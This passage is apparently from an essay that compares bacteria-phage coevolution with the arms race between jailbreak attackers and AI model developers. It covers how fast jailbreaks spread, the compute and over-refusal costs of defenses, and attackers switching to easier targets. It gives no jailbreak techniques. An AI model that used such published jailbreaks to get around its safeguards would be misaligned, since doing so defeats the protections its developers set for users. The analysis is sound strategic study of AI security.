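Natural selection can keep only variants that already exist and work now, which is why Hillis's networks got stuck. Engineers can accept a worse design for a while because they expect a better one to follow, and they can prepare for attacks that nobody has tried. The bacteria and the snakes also had no equivalent of interpretability. Coevolution is therefore a better guide to contests of trial and error than to what happens when one side starts to understand the other.

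People can also copy each other directly. A useful mutation usually has to spread over many generations, but a published jailbreak can reach thousands of attackers in a day. Similarly, the owner of a closed model can patch it for every user at once.

Phages and bacteria both lost some fitness by being good against many opponents, which slowed their arms race. An attacker on AI models can copy and store every published jailbreak for almost nothing, while each additional defense may require more computation and make the model refuse more harmless requests by mistake. Attackers are therefore less likely than parasites to lose an old method, and if a developer drops an old defense, the old attack may return immediately.

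Finally, most of these experiments involve only two opponents. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* reports that 54 percent of the sampled bacteria of one species resisted the original phage after two weeks when no other bacterial species were present. In a mixed community, resistance appeared only in week six, in 4 percent of the sampled bacteria of that species. Attackers on AI models also have several possible targets. If they leave a hard target for an easier one, the first will face fewer attackers even though neither side has won.
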